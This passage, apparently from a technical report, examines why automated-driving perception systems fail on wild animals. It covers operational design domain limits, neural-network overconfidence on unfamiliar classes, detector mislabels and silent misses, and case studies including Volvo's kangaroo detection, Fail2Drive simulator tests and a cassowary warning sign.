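But a limit protects people only if the system can detect in time that it has reached that limit. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* asks developers to show that the vehicle detects when its defined conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. In a draft of the ODD standard, ISO (2022) required developers to define conditions the system can be aware of, and called for the system to forecast an approaching boundary early enough to act. "No driving after dark" meets these requirements because sunset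 is predictable. "No heavy rain" mostly meets them because there is usually some warning before rain.

"No animals" does not work as a limit on the design domain. The only way to discover that the condition has been broken is to detect an animal, which the model may be unable to do. Even perfect detection can come too late. A car at 90 km/h that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 57 metres to stop. If a deer steps out 40 metres ahead, the car reaches it in 1.6 seconds without braking. A level 3 system, which relies on a person to take over on request, is supposed to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, so the collision would happen before the handover.

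Monitors that check the domain while the car is driving can be much slower than this. Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, added a second output to a segmentation network to redraw the camera image from the network's internal features. They trained it on 2,392 simulated images of dawn, expecting it to redraw other conditions less accurately, and tested it on 1,775 new dawn images and 13,921 images of conditions such as night, fog and winter. The scores for single dawn and non-dawn images overlapped. The dawn and non-dawn sequences separated completely when the scores were averaged over 50 images, which takes ten seconds at the dataset's five images per second.

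Ten seconds is quick enough to notice nightfall, but a car at 90 km/h covers 250 metres in that time. Sämann and Gross expect a higher frame rate to shorten the wait. A distant deer would still hardly change their score, because it measures how well the network reconstructs the entire image.

SAE International's own definitions also count against the excuse. They make object and event detection and response part of the driving task, so the system is responsible for noticing and reacting to things on the road within its ODD. Normal operation explicitly includes responding to urgent, safety-critical objects and events. In one SAE example, a driverless vehicle responds safely to an object it has not identified, stopping because the object looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant then looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to continue.

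A wild animal on a permitted road is therefore better understood as an event inside the ODD, even when it is completely unfamiliar to the model. A developer who writes "no animals" in restrictive mode changes the wording of the ODD but doesn't give the car a new way to avoid animals.

The ODD can still reduce the danger by setting conditions that the system can check. Fenced motorways should have fewer large animals, and lower speeds help with any obstacle. At 60 km/h, the car in the earlier calculation would stop in about 28 metres, short of the deer 40 metres ahead. These limits make encounters rarer or less severe, but some will still happen. ISO accepts that no practical ODD can cover everything in the place where a system operates, and calls for fallback manoeuvres when the system leaves its ODD.

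### Human descriptions and the model's numbers

The picture with W, C and M does not show that developers describe C in words such as "country road" and "light rain", while a vision model receives arrays of numbers. Ryan and McDermid, in their position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, argue that these descriptions are fundamentally different and that relying too much on the human one creates false confidence.

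Engineers use the ODD to choose training data, design tests and decide where the system may operate. If the model divides up the world differently, the data, tests and operating limits can all miss the same failures. A condition that is difficult for people, such as fog, may not be equally difficult for the model, and the model can mistake a mural that no driver would notice for a bus. Ryan and McDermid also cite the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The automated system kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle and lost track of her path, even though "pedestrian" is a clear term in an ODD.

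They think that a more detailed ODD, more edge cases and more training data would at best close some of the gaps, perhaps at a cost out of proportion to the benefit. They propose probing the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works. Safety engineers would translate the gaps into terms they can use, then look for protection elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous enough and they had no better way to cover it.

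The best reply, from Abrecht and colleagues, accepts that the ODD, which people describe by meaning, differs from the distribution of sensor data that enters the network. They point out that nobody can specify a domain pixel by pixel, because the number of combinations is practically infinite, so they use the ODD to guide data collection. If a team records in many real places and conditions, its images will include textures, shadows and other details that nobody thought to write down. This works only for the places and conditions the team records, and Abrecht and colleagues accept that a gap between the data and the ODD will always remain.

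People also have to act on the description. In its 2022 draft, ISO asked for an ODD that drivers and dispatchers can understand, so that they can respect its limits. A dispatcher can keep cars in the depot when snow is forecast, but cannot act on a limit defined as a region in a space of several million pixel values.

The experiment by Sämann and Gross partly supports each side. Their segmentation network, trained only on dawn images, was drastically less accurate in other conditions, so ordinary words for season, weather and light predicted where it would do badly. Across all the test images, however, the redrawing score alone did not predict how accurately the network would label a particular image, so a single number may not be enough to identify a model's real domain. The images were simulated and the training covered one condition, which makes the result weak evidence about models trained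 on varied real roads.

The human description seems indispensable for deciding where a car may go, and interrogation could add a record of where the model fails within those limits. It is unclear whether this would work at a useful scale. Ryan and McDermid report no trial of their method and are unsure how feasible it is. Retraining is a further problem because each new version of the model may have different gaps, and engineers would then have to revise the safety measures they had built around the old gaps.

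## Why a network gives a confident answer about an animal it has never seen

When a kangaroo hops onto the road, a detector with no kangaroo class may report a pedestrian with 94% confidence. Part of the reason is softmax, which turns the network's raw class scores, called logits, into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose the logits are 6 for pedestrian, 3 for cyclist and 2 for car. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 20.1 and 7.4, totaling 430.9, so pedestrian gets 93.6%, cyclist 4.7% and car 1.7%.

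Subtracting 5 from all three logits leaves 1, −2 and −3. The exponentials shrink to about 2.72, 0.14 and 0.05, but the pedestrian still gets 93.6%. Subtracting any constant c multiplies every exponential by exp(−c), which cancels:

exp(zᵢ − c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − c) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only the gaps between logits affect the shares. A gap of 3 makes the pedestrian's share about 20 times the cyclist's, whether the logits are 6 and 3 or 1 and −2. If a high logit means the image contains many of the patterns the network learned for pedestrians, the second case has much less evidence for a pedestrian, but the reported confidence is the same.

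The level of the logits carries some information. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) compared the largest softmax share with the largest logit as ways to tell familiar image classes from new ones. The largest logit did better on all five pairings of familiar and new classes, but it raised AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.033. Most of the problem must therefore arise earlier, when the network computes the logits.

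Detectors that score each class separately can also give confident answers about objects outside their class list. They typically use the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns a logit of 6 into 99.8% and a logit of 1 into 73%, so the size of the logit affects the score. In 2020, Dhamija and colleagues showed that RetinaNet, a detector of this type, could label an unlisted object "cow" with a score of 0.77.

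### Far from the training data

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, wrote that a network's behaviour is not well defined for inputs far from its training set. For one very common family of networks, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what happens there. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The theorem takes almost any input x and multiplies it by a growing number α. As α increases, the softmax share of one class approaches 100%:

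lim (α → ∞) maxₖ pₖ(αx) = 1

The proof uses a straight line outwards from the origin through x. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line cannot leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others keeps growing.

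Suppose that in this last region the logit is 2α + 1 for car and 1.5α + 3 for person. At α = 1, the network gives car a probability of 18%. This rises to 50% at α = 4, 95% at α = 10 and 99.97% at α = 20. The theorem requires that no two classes have logits that change in exactly the same way within a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the result because the gap between them still grows without limit.

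Not every classifier gives confident answers far from its training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on training examples. Far from all the examples, these functions approach zero, and Hein and colleagues proved that the network then assigns the classes nearly equal probabilities.

The theorem does not directly apply to camera images, because pixel values have a maximum and multiplying an image by a large enough number exceeds it. But the effect can still occur within the valid range. Hein and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and scaled up random noise until the network gave 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, the network still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images, though a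 road camera doesn't record images like these.

Their results on real photographs are more relevant to animals. As a possible remedy, they also added noise images to the training set and trained the network to assign equal probability to every class, both on these images and on the nearby variations that made it most confident. The table shows the average confidence of the network trained on CIFAR-10 before and after this remedy.

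| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |

The remedy reduced confidence on noise to the minimum possible with ten classes and helped a great deal with house numbers, but it made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes include camels and kangaroos. The theorem therefore explains only part of the overconfidence, and probably not the part that matters most for animals. A photo of a kangaroo on a road resembles the training images much more than random noise does, and that resemblance can itself cause the mistake. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confidently mistake new classes for similar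 known ones.

### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer looked for an explanation in the layer just before the logits. At that point, the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers called features, many of which are large when a particular learned pattern is present. The logit for class k is a weighted sum of them:

logitₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ × zⱼ

Here zⱼ is the strength of feature j, and wₖⱼ is its weight for class k. Training produces features that help separate the listed classes, and a feature for a kangaroo's pouch or a camel's hump wouldn't help with that. The familiarity hypothesis is that when the top logit falls for a new kind of object, it does so mainly because familiar features are missing, with very little contribution from the presence of something new.

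In one experiment, researchers trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then showed it images from all ten. They counted a feature as active if its value passed a cut-off, which was the same for every image. Images from the six known classes activated about ten features on average, while images from the other four activated about six.

Dietterich and Guyer ran a second experiment to check whether the missing features belonged to the object or to its surroundings. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, birds and trains, then blurred only the object in each picture, so any feature that changed had to depend on the object. They took 857 pictures of classes the network had not learned, such as cats and buses, and calculated how much each type of feature lowered the top logit compared with its usual value. In the picture with the lowest top logit, the total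 fall was about 7.5, and 6.2 of that came from features that normally signal the object's presence. The same type of feature accounted for virtually all the variation across the 857 pictures.

If the hypothesis is right, a familiar object should look new when part of it is hidden. Blurring the known objects reduced AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, barely better than chance. On a road, a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car could be flagged as an unfamiliar object. A kangaroo beside the parked car can go unflagged because the car activates enough familiar features to keep the whole-image score normal. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately, but this helps only if the detector finds the kangaroo.

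They also predicted that a richer set of features would help, and tested this by adding 80 extra classes to the training of a ten-class network. AUROC for distinguishing the ten classes from new ones rose from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score excluded the extra classes. This is a reason to train on animals even when the car doesn't need to identify them by name.

The blurring experiment also shows that the signal can be weak. Its AUROC of 0.67 means that a new object had a lower top logit than a familiar one in only about two pairs out of three. New objects have fewer familiar features on average, but some have plenty. An upright kangaroo has a head, a torso and two long legs. If the network's features for pedestrians respond to these, the pedestrian logit can be high, and the tail won't lower it if no feature responds to the tail.

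### Features lost in the last step

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues amended this explanation in *COSTARR* (2025) with the attenuation hypothesis. They argue that the features can contain signs of novelty that the network discards when it computes the logits. For each class, the network assigns small weights to features that matter only for other classes. This helps it tell the listed classes apart, but it also weakens evidence that the object belongs to none of them.

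Suppose a network trained on people and dogs has one feature for an upright outline and one for fur. The "person" class gives the outline a weight of 2 and fur a weight of 0.05, while the "dog" class gives the outline a weight of 0 and fur a weight of 1. A person with an outline strength of 3 and no fur gets a person logit of 6. A kangaroo with an outline strength of 2.5 and a fur strength of 4 gets 5.2 for person and 4 for dog, which softmax converts to 77% confidence that it is a person. The kangaroo's fur strength of 4 clearly distinguishes it from a person, who has 0, but the small fur weight reduces that difference to 0.2 in the person logit.

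An unexpected feature can still affect the output when its weights are small. If the feature is strong enough, it can raise a logit and make the network more confident in a wrong answer.

Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with one of the thousand classes in ImageNet, a large photo collection. They compared 40 pictures from the class with the 40 unfamiliar pictures that the network most confidently placed in it. The average logit was 8.96 for the class's own pictures and 8.14 for the unfamiliar ones, so the two groups are hard to separate by logit. Their own score also measures how closely the features, before and after weighting, match the average for the winning class. On that score, the class's own pictures averaged 0.65 and the unfamiliar ones averaged 0.37.

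The unweighted features are not enough. Dietterich and Guyer measured how far an image's features lie from the average of the nearest known class, and on CIFAR-10 this gave an AUROC of only 0.60, against 0.88 for the largest logit. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore use both kinds of information. They also note that studies disagree about whether unfamiliar images produce weaker or stronger features overall, so the drop from ten active features to six may not hold for every network. Their amendment does not help when no feature responds to the new part of an object. In the example, fur can serve as evidence only because the training list included dogs.

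### A wrong label or a silent miss

Unlike a classifier, a detector can fail by outputting nothing. When an image contains an animal outside the detector's listed classes, the detector may draw a box around the animal and label it as one of those classes. Or it may silently miss the animal, drawing no box because every class score falls below the threshold or because it classifies the region as background.

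*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a Faster R-CNN detector trained on BDD100K, which has no animal classes, made a high-confidence prediction for a moose. *Right-Sizing Confidence*, an article about this work, says the detector mistook the moose for a pedestrian. A companion paper, *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), reports a deer labelled as a pedestrian, in a figure that shows pedestrian scores of 85% and 98%. These examples show that the mistake can happen, but not how often.

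The 2020 study by Dhamija and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because newer detectors have replaced the ones it tested. Besides the elephants labelled as a cow and a horse, it includes a patch of plain background that a detector labelled a train with a score of 0.86. The researchers also found a weakness in the YOLO family of detectors, which first score whether a region contains any listed object. Many unlisted objects also received high scores at this step.

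Newer detectors still make such mistakes. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) tested a YOLOv10 detector trained on BDD100K on 1,000 pictures of objects that resemble its training classes but belong to none of them. It produced 701 false detections. These were in at most 701 pictures, so at least 299 pictures had no detections.

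*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a detector outputs no boxes for the everyday photographs that researchers commonly use to test detectors on unfamiliar objects. A Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K output none for 59% of the pictures in one collection and 45% in another. Many of these pictures have nothing to do with roads, so the figures are not miss rates for animals. They do show that silent misses are common enough to matter, but AUROC and FPR95 leave out such misses when researchers calculate these metrics only from the boxes a detector outputs.

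Whether an animal gets a wrong label or no box seems to depend on how closely it resembles the listed classes. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors located objects similar to those classes more easily than dissimilar ones, but also mislabelled them more often. The familiarity hypothesis would predict this, because an animal that activates many familiar features gets a high score for some listed class, while one that activates few gets low scores for all of them. A detector with a horse class may therefore label a moose as a horse, while one trained only on traffic may miss it unless its shape resembles a pedestrian's.

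### Which error is worse for braking

For a large animal in the car's lane, a silent miss is usually worse than a wrong label. In the earlier calculation, a car travelling at 90 km/h needs 57 metres to stop. If a moose is standing 80 metres ahead, and the detector immediately labels it "pedestrian" and the planner brakes, the car stops with 23 metres to spare. If the camera is the only sensor that could detect the moose, and the detector draws no box until the moose is 40 metres away, the car hits it at about 56 km/h.

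Some fixes for wrong labels can therefore make braking worse. Wu and colleagues retrained their detector with about 2,000 extra pictures of unlisted objects, which they treated as background. False detections on the 1,000 test pictures fell from 701 to 133, while accuracy on listed objects fell by only about one percentage point. By their measure this is a large improvement, since the ideal number of detections on these pictures is zero. But at least 867 of the 1,000 pictures now produce no box, even though they still contain unlisted objects. If one of those objects were in the road, the retraining would have replaced a wrong label with no detection at all.

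Wu and colleagues also tested a filter that checks each box after detection and changes its label to "OOD" if the object looks unfamiliar. On the original detector, it reduced false detections from 701 to 363. Retraining achieved a larger reduction, but the filter keeps the other 338 boxes under the new label, so a planner could still brake for them.

A wrong label does no harm if the box is in the right place and the planner would respond to both classes in the same way. Labelling a stationary moose "pedestrian" is therefore harmless, but giving a moving deer the same label may be harmful. Suppose a deer is 6 metres to the side of the lane, and a car 50 metres away is travelling at 90 km/h and will pass it in two seconds. Using a pedestrian's walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, the planner predicts that the deer will still be 3 metres from the lane when the car passes. If the deer instead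 bounds towards the road at 10 metres per second, it reaches the lane in 0.6 seconds, when the car is 35 metres away and cannot stop in time.

A wrong label can also have the same effect as failing to detect the animal. BDD100K's ten classes include traffic signs and traffic lights, and if a network labels a moose at the edge of the road as a sign, that label would not make the planner brake.

False detections can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because it mistakes a patch of background for a train may be hit from behind. The right detection threshold therefore depends on speed, following traffic and whether another sensor can confirm the obstacle.

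When a roadside camera mislabels an animal, the harm depends on the rule that controls the warning sign. A moose labelled "person" still triggers a sign that flashes for any large moving object, but not one that flashes only for "deer".

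## Wild animals on the road: what tests and incidents show

A collision with an animal can result from a failure in sensing, recognition or response. The sensors may not pick up the animal, as when a grey cat crosses grey tarmac in the dark and leaves almost no trace in the image. The software may fail to recognise an animal that the sensors did capture, by drawing no box, choosing the wrong class or putting the box at the wrong distance. Even after a correct detection, the planner may respond badly, or the animal may already be too close for the car to avoid. Better sensors help with the first kind of failure but do not fix a faulty planner.

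### How often drivers hit animals

Human drivers in the United States hit deer about 2.1 million times a year, according to *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (Puppala, Sarasua and colleagues, 2025), causing roughly 440 deaths, 59,000 injuries and $10 billion in economic damage. US insurers received 1.8 million claims for animal collisions between July 2023 and June 2024, about 1.3 million of them for deer. *Spot-the-Camel* (AlNujaidi, AlHabib and AlOdhieb, 2023) cites far lower figures of 247,000 deer collisions and 200 deaths a year. The underlying sources probably count different things, such as police reports and insurance claims.

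Heavier animals kill more people per collision. AlNujaidi and colleagues cite 4,092 moose collisions in one year in Sweden, 5% of them fatal, and 22,897 camel collisions in Saudi Arabia between 2015 and 2018. They give a fatality rate of up to 25% for camels, which often fall through the windscreen. If that rate applied to every recorded collision, more than 5,700 people would have died in those four years, so the rate probably covers only serious crashes.

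Kangaroos account for 80% of animal collisions in Australia, according to ITS International, so a detector without a kangaroo class cannot identify the animal that drivers there hit most. A 2015 Volvo Cars press release put kangaroo strikes at over 20,000 a year, while Just Auto puts them at close to 16,000. All three cite the same motoring body, the National Roads and Motorists' Association.

Drivers rarely need to identify an animal before braking for it. They more often struggle to see it and stop in time. Most deer collisions happen at dawn, at dusk or at night. Puppala and colleagues cite a survey in which thermal cameras found 92.3% of deer and spotlights found 54.4%, even though the people using the spotlights, unlike most drivers, were looking for deer.

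Volvo gave the human reaction time as about 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for its computer. Under the braking assumed earlier, a person driving at 90 km/h would need about 75 metres to stop. A car that reacted in 0.05 seconds would need about 46 metres, but it can react only once its computer has detected the animal.

The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017) repeats the motoring association's advice to slow down at twilight and to brake without swerving. Fixed warning signs do little because drivers get used to them. Well-maintained fences combined with wildlife crossings can prevent more than 80% of deer collisions, but they cost too much for most roads. This is why carmakers and road authorities are interested in cameras.

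### Volvo and the hopping kangaroo

Volvo knew that its first animal detection system would not cover kangaroos. Before the system went on sale, Volvo safety engineer Martin Magnusson said in CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection* that it focused on larger animals such as moose and cows, which cause the worst injuries. In 2015 the company sent a team to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to film kangaroos by the roadside. The cars used a radar in the grille to find moving objects and a camera in the windscreen to work out which way those objects were going.

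Volvo told the Australian broadcaster ABC that after 18 months it still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos, the World Economic Forum reported in July 2017. The cars used the ground as their reference point for distance, according to ITS International. David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, said that a kangaroo in mid-air "actually looks like it's further away, then it lands and it looks closer". SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that the same system had no problem with deer or caribou.

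A little geometry shows how such an error can arise. On a flat road, a camera can estimate an object's distance from the point where it meets the ground, because nearer points appear lower in the image. If the object's feet are off the ground, the line of sight through them reaches the road further away:

estimated distance = true distance × h / (h − a)

Here h is the height of the camera and a is the height of the feet, both measured from the road. Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres up and a kangaroo is 30 metres away. While the kangaroo stands, a is zero and the estimate is correct. At the top of a hop, when its feet are half a metre up, the estimate is about 47 metres. It lands about a third of a second later, and in that time the estimate falls by 17 metres, in addition to any decrease from the car's own approach. A tracker using these estimates would calculate that the animal was moving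 towards the car at about 50 metres per second.

Volvo's actual calculation was probably more complex. None of these reports explains why the radar, which measures distance without any assumption about the ground, didn't correct the error.

The kangaroo case fell outside both of the boundaries described earlier. The animal was new to a system built around moose, and Volvo had not developed the first version for Australian road conditions. But the reported failure had a third cause, the assumption that an animal keeps its feet on the road. Adding "kangaroo" to the class list would not fix that problem, and a bounding deer in Sweden also violates the assumption.

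Volvo's own documentation suggests that the system's success with moose was also narrower than the news reports implied. According to *Detection of obstacles with City Safety*, a page of Volvo's owner's manual, the system works best when it has a clear side view of a large animal that is standing still or walking slowly. Volvo warns that it cannot detect large animals that are running, facing towards or away from the car, or partly hidden, and that it cannot detect dogs or cats at all. The system therefore cannot detect a moose that runs out from behind a tree, even though the species and the road are familiar.

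In 2017 Volvo still expected to find a technical solution for kangaroos, according to Just Auto. In August 2026 it announced a different approach to animals, a Large Animal Alert that warns drivers when another connected car has detected a large animal on or near the road ahead. The company listed Europe, the United States and Canada as markets for the feature, but not Australia. The alert gives following drivers more time to slow down, but the first car to reach the animal still has to detect it on its own.

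### Swapping pedestrians for animals in a simulator

Researchers use simulation to test how driving models respond to animals such as zebras, because they can't repeatedly release one in front of a real car. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests models in CARLA, a driving simulator that many research groups use to train and compare them. The test is "closed-loop", meaning that the model steers and brakes the simulated car and its actions affect what happens next, whereas a test on recorded images would score only the model's labels.

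The test consists of 100 pairs of short routes, about 219 metres long on average. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road and traffic. One contains a situation from the standard simulator, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and the other changes one thing, such as replacing the pedestrian with an animal. If a model passes the first route and fails the second, the change very likely caused the failure. There are 17 kinds of changed scene, including cars parked at odd angles, stop signs under snow and a wall with a photograph of a road printed on it.

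Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven driving models on every route with three random seeds and compared their success rates. A model succeeds on a route if it finishes in time without a violation.

| Model | What it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One front camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
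| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One front camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

The average success rate fell from 63% to 48% on the changed routes, a relative drop of 22.8%. The routes were still passable, since a hand-written program with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of them. SimLingo had the second-largest drop despite building on a vision-language model, which is pretrained on large collections of images and text.

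The animals reduced driving performance comparatively little. For each category of scene, Gerstenecker and colleagues combined the success rate with a driving score that penalises infractions, and averaged the result over the four strongest models. This combined score fell by 7.2% on scenes that call for braking, which include the animals, and by about 34% on scenes where the car has to steer around something unfamiliar. The 7.2% also covers obscured stop signs, braking cars with broken brake lights and vehicles that ignore right of way, so it does not measure the effect of animals alone.

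The gap may exist because the models had already learned how to respond to a pedestrian crossing the road, and an animal crossing calls for the same response. Going around an obstacle is harder, and the models scored poorly even on familiar versions of that task.

In the animal scenes, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to animals with visible, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras. They often misclassified or ignored compact or low animals, such as pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to label a long-legged animal as a pedestrian and draw the box around its legs. This fits the earlier evidence on wrong labels and silent misses, though here the wrong label was useful because it made the car brake. The road, light and traffic stayed the same, so the difference in responses reflects a purely semantic shift.

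Other scenes show whether a model failed to recognise an obstacle or failed to respond to it. When unfamiliar objects blocked the lane, TransFuser++ drew no box around them, although they were plainly visible in its lidar data. When vehicles blocked the whole road, the same model correctly detected a vehicle but still planned to drive on at full speed. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so detection errors cannot explain why its combined score fell by 69.5% on fully blocked roads. The models had trained only on obstacles they could pass and had never learned to stop and wait, so even perfect kangaroo detection would not fix this failure.

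These results provide little evidence about how often a car on sale today would hit a deer. CARLA's graphics are only roughly realistic, the seven models are research systems, and the standard simulator includes no animals, so none of the models could have learned about them there. The 100 pairs cover 17 kinds of scene, or about six pairs per kind on average, which is enough to show a pattern but not to rank species. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that success in the simulator is not sufficient for safety on real roads, but argue that it is necessary. Their claim that it is necessary is debatable, since a model trained on real footage could fail in CARLA just because the graphics differ from that footage.

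### A warning sign for cassowaries

A roadside camera system can successfully detect a rare animal if engineers build it for that animal and keep retraining its software. The best-documented example comes from Far North Queensland, where cars are a serious threat to the cassowary, a large flightless bird. Li, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Endangered Alert*, ran a cassowary detection system there from February to June 2024. It filmed the road with a thermal camera and two colour cameras, one with a wide view and one with a narrow view for distant objects. When the software detected a cassowary on or near the road, an electronic sign warned approaching drivers.

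The team had little training data. In an average week they counted 17 cassowaries, on a road where they recorded more than 60,000 vehicles. They started with 89 colour photographs of cassowaries from the internet and seven thermal images, cut out the birds and pasted them onto pictures of the site. The first detector they deployed was trained on these composites. It sent about 1.5% of its recordings to a server, mostly frames in which it had reported a cassowary, rightly or wrongly.

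On the server, a larger vision-language model labelled the birds without human help. This model also had limited ability to recognise cassowaries, so Li and colleagues had it search for additional related terms, such as "flightless bird" and "black ratite" (ratites are the group that includes ostriches and emus). The extra terms raised its labelling accuracy on field images (mean average precision) from 0.683 to 0.795. They then retrained the field detector on the new labels and repeated the cycle to produce nine further versions.

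The first detector, trained only on composites, found the cassowary in 4.2% of the frames that showed one within 100 metres. The version from late April found it in 73.7%, and the last version, from June, in 78.5%. Between 100 and 200 metres, the last version found it in only 30% of frames. All ten versions gave false alarms on less than 0.4% of test images without a cassowary.

The 4.2% is striking because the system was designed around the cassowary, and "cassowary" was on the class list from the first day. The first detector failed because of covariate shift, the difference between photographs from the internet and real birds at that roadside. There was no semantic shift, and the birds were within the design domain. AlNujaidi and colleagues developed their camel detector on just 250 images from online sources, so a good score on such pictures could collapse in the same way on a desert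 road.

The sign was live for the last 62 days. In that time the system correctly reported 194 cassowary sightings, missed six and raised 59 false alarms, slightly less than one a day. Its recall was 97%, and 77% of its reports were right. These figures are much better than the frame-by-frame results because the system combined evidence from many frames and several cameras before it triggered an alert. The detector has many chances to spot a bird that takes several seconds to cross. Combining frames also means that a false detection in one of them need not set off the sign, which matters a great deal when the system examines 1.4 million colour images a day.

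The recall is probably overstated because the detector first reported the sightings, and people then checked them against the recordings. They found the six misses by inspecting recorded video, but they could have overlooked a bird that no version of the detector flagged. Training has a similar weakness because it mostly uses frames in which the detector already reported something. Li and colleagues also did not measure whether drivers slowed down or hit fewer birds.

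The deployed detector was trained on images taken in March and April, and its false alarms rose slightly in early June, when the weather changed. Even a fixed camera can therefore produce images that differ from the detector's training data within a few weeks. Vehicles, people, vegetation, other animals and shadows usually caused the false alarms.

### Look-alikes of the Big Five

The cassowary system had one target and little around it that looked similar. An African reserve has many large animals, so a camera system meant to detect the dangerous ones will also record others. In *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the Big Five (buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino) and then tested them on impala, zebra, cheetah, giraffe, wildebeest and hippo. They chose most of these species because the animals can resemble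 one of the five. A cheetah's spots can look like a leopard's in poor light, and a hippo has roughly the build of a rhino.

The classifiers could only choose among the Big Five, so they labelled every zebra as one of them. Muthivhi and colleagues tested whether a score for how unusual an image is could detect these mistakes. The common score based on the largest softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.744 with the best underlying network, and the best method they compared reached 0.824.

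The best underlying network was trained on ImageNet, a general photo collection, and beat three networks trained specifically on wildlife. With SpeciesNet, which can classify up to 2,000 kinds of animal, the same softmax score reached only 0.523, barely above chance. This is surprising because SpeciesNet was very likely trained on all eleven species. Muthivhi and colleagues conclude that general features work better for this purpose. But they froze each network and trained only a small classifier on top, and the SpeciesNet classifier did poorly even on the Big Five, recognising 8% of lions. The comparison may reflect how well each network suits that procedure more than what it has learned about animals.

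The study tests a near-OOD semantic shift. Its images came from camera traps, which photograph passing animals at close range in the bush, so the scores do not transfer directly to a road. The study also does not measure failures to detect an animal, because another program, MegaDetector, first cropped the pictures to the animals, and any animal it missed never reached the classifiers.

Confusing a wildebeest with a buffalo matters less for a warning sign than for a device that drives away particular species with a buzzer or firecrackers. Such a device would frighten the wrong animals, and people nearby might stop trusting it.

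### Robotaxis and pets in the dark

Driverless taxis still have trouble with cats and dogs, mainly at night, even though both are familiar animals and are among COCO's 80 classes. On 3 October 2026, Elon Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, would run until 11 pm instead of 10 pm. He said the main remaining problem was how to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Popa (2026) notes in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* that the service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025, so even the extended hours are shorter than the original ones.

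A gray kitten on a dark road is an extreme case of covariate shift. The kitten belongs to a known class, but the camera receives so little light and contrast that its pixels may hardly differ from the road's. Neither a longer class list nor a better strangeness score would help, because the image contains almost no information about the animal. Musk maintains that cameras can see very well in the dark if the software works directly from the light that reaches the sensor. Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, reads this as a description of what the software might achieve, not of how the Austin cars perform now.

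Meanwhile, Tesla has narrowed the operational design domain in Austin with an 11 pm closing time. A car can check the time, but it can't check that a road will be free of animals. In early October, though, the sun sets in Austin soon after 7 pm, so the limit still allows nearly four hours of driving in the dark. It reduces the number of encounters with hard-to-see pets without making each one easier to handle.

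Other sensors can detect animals that ordinary cameras miss. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi fleet, supplements its cameras with lidar and radar, which don't depend on daylight. Thermal cameras detect body heat. Puppala and colleagues trained a detector on more than 12,000 thermal images of deer from Mars Hill, North Carolina, and report 88–92% detection accuracy in difficult conditions where ordinary cameras stay below 60%. Their prototype's camera had a resolution of only 256 × 192 pixels, which limited its range, and they had to mount it on a windscreen wiper because thermal sensors do not work properly through car glass. The detector also recognised only deer, so it addressed poor visibility but not the problem of species missing from a model's list of classes.

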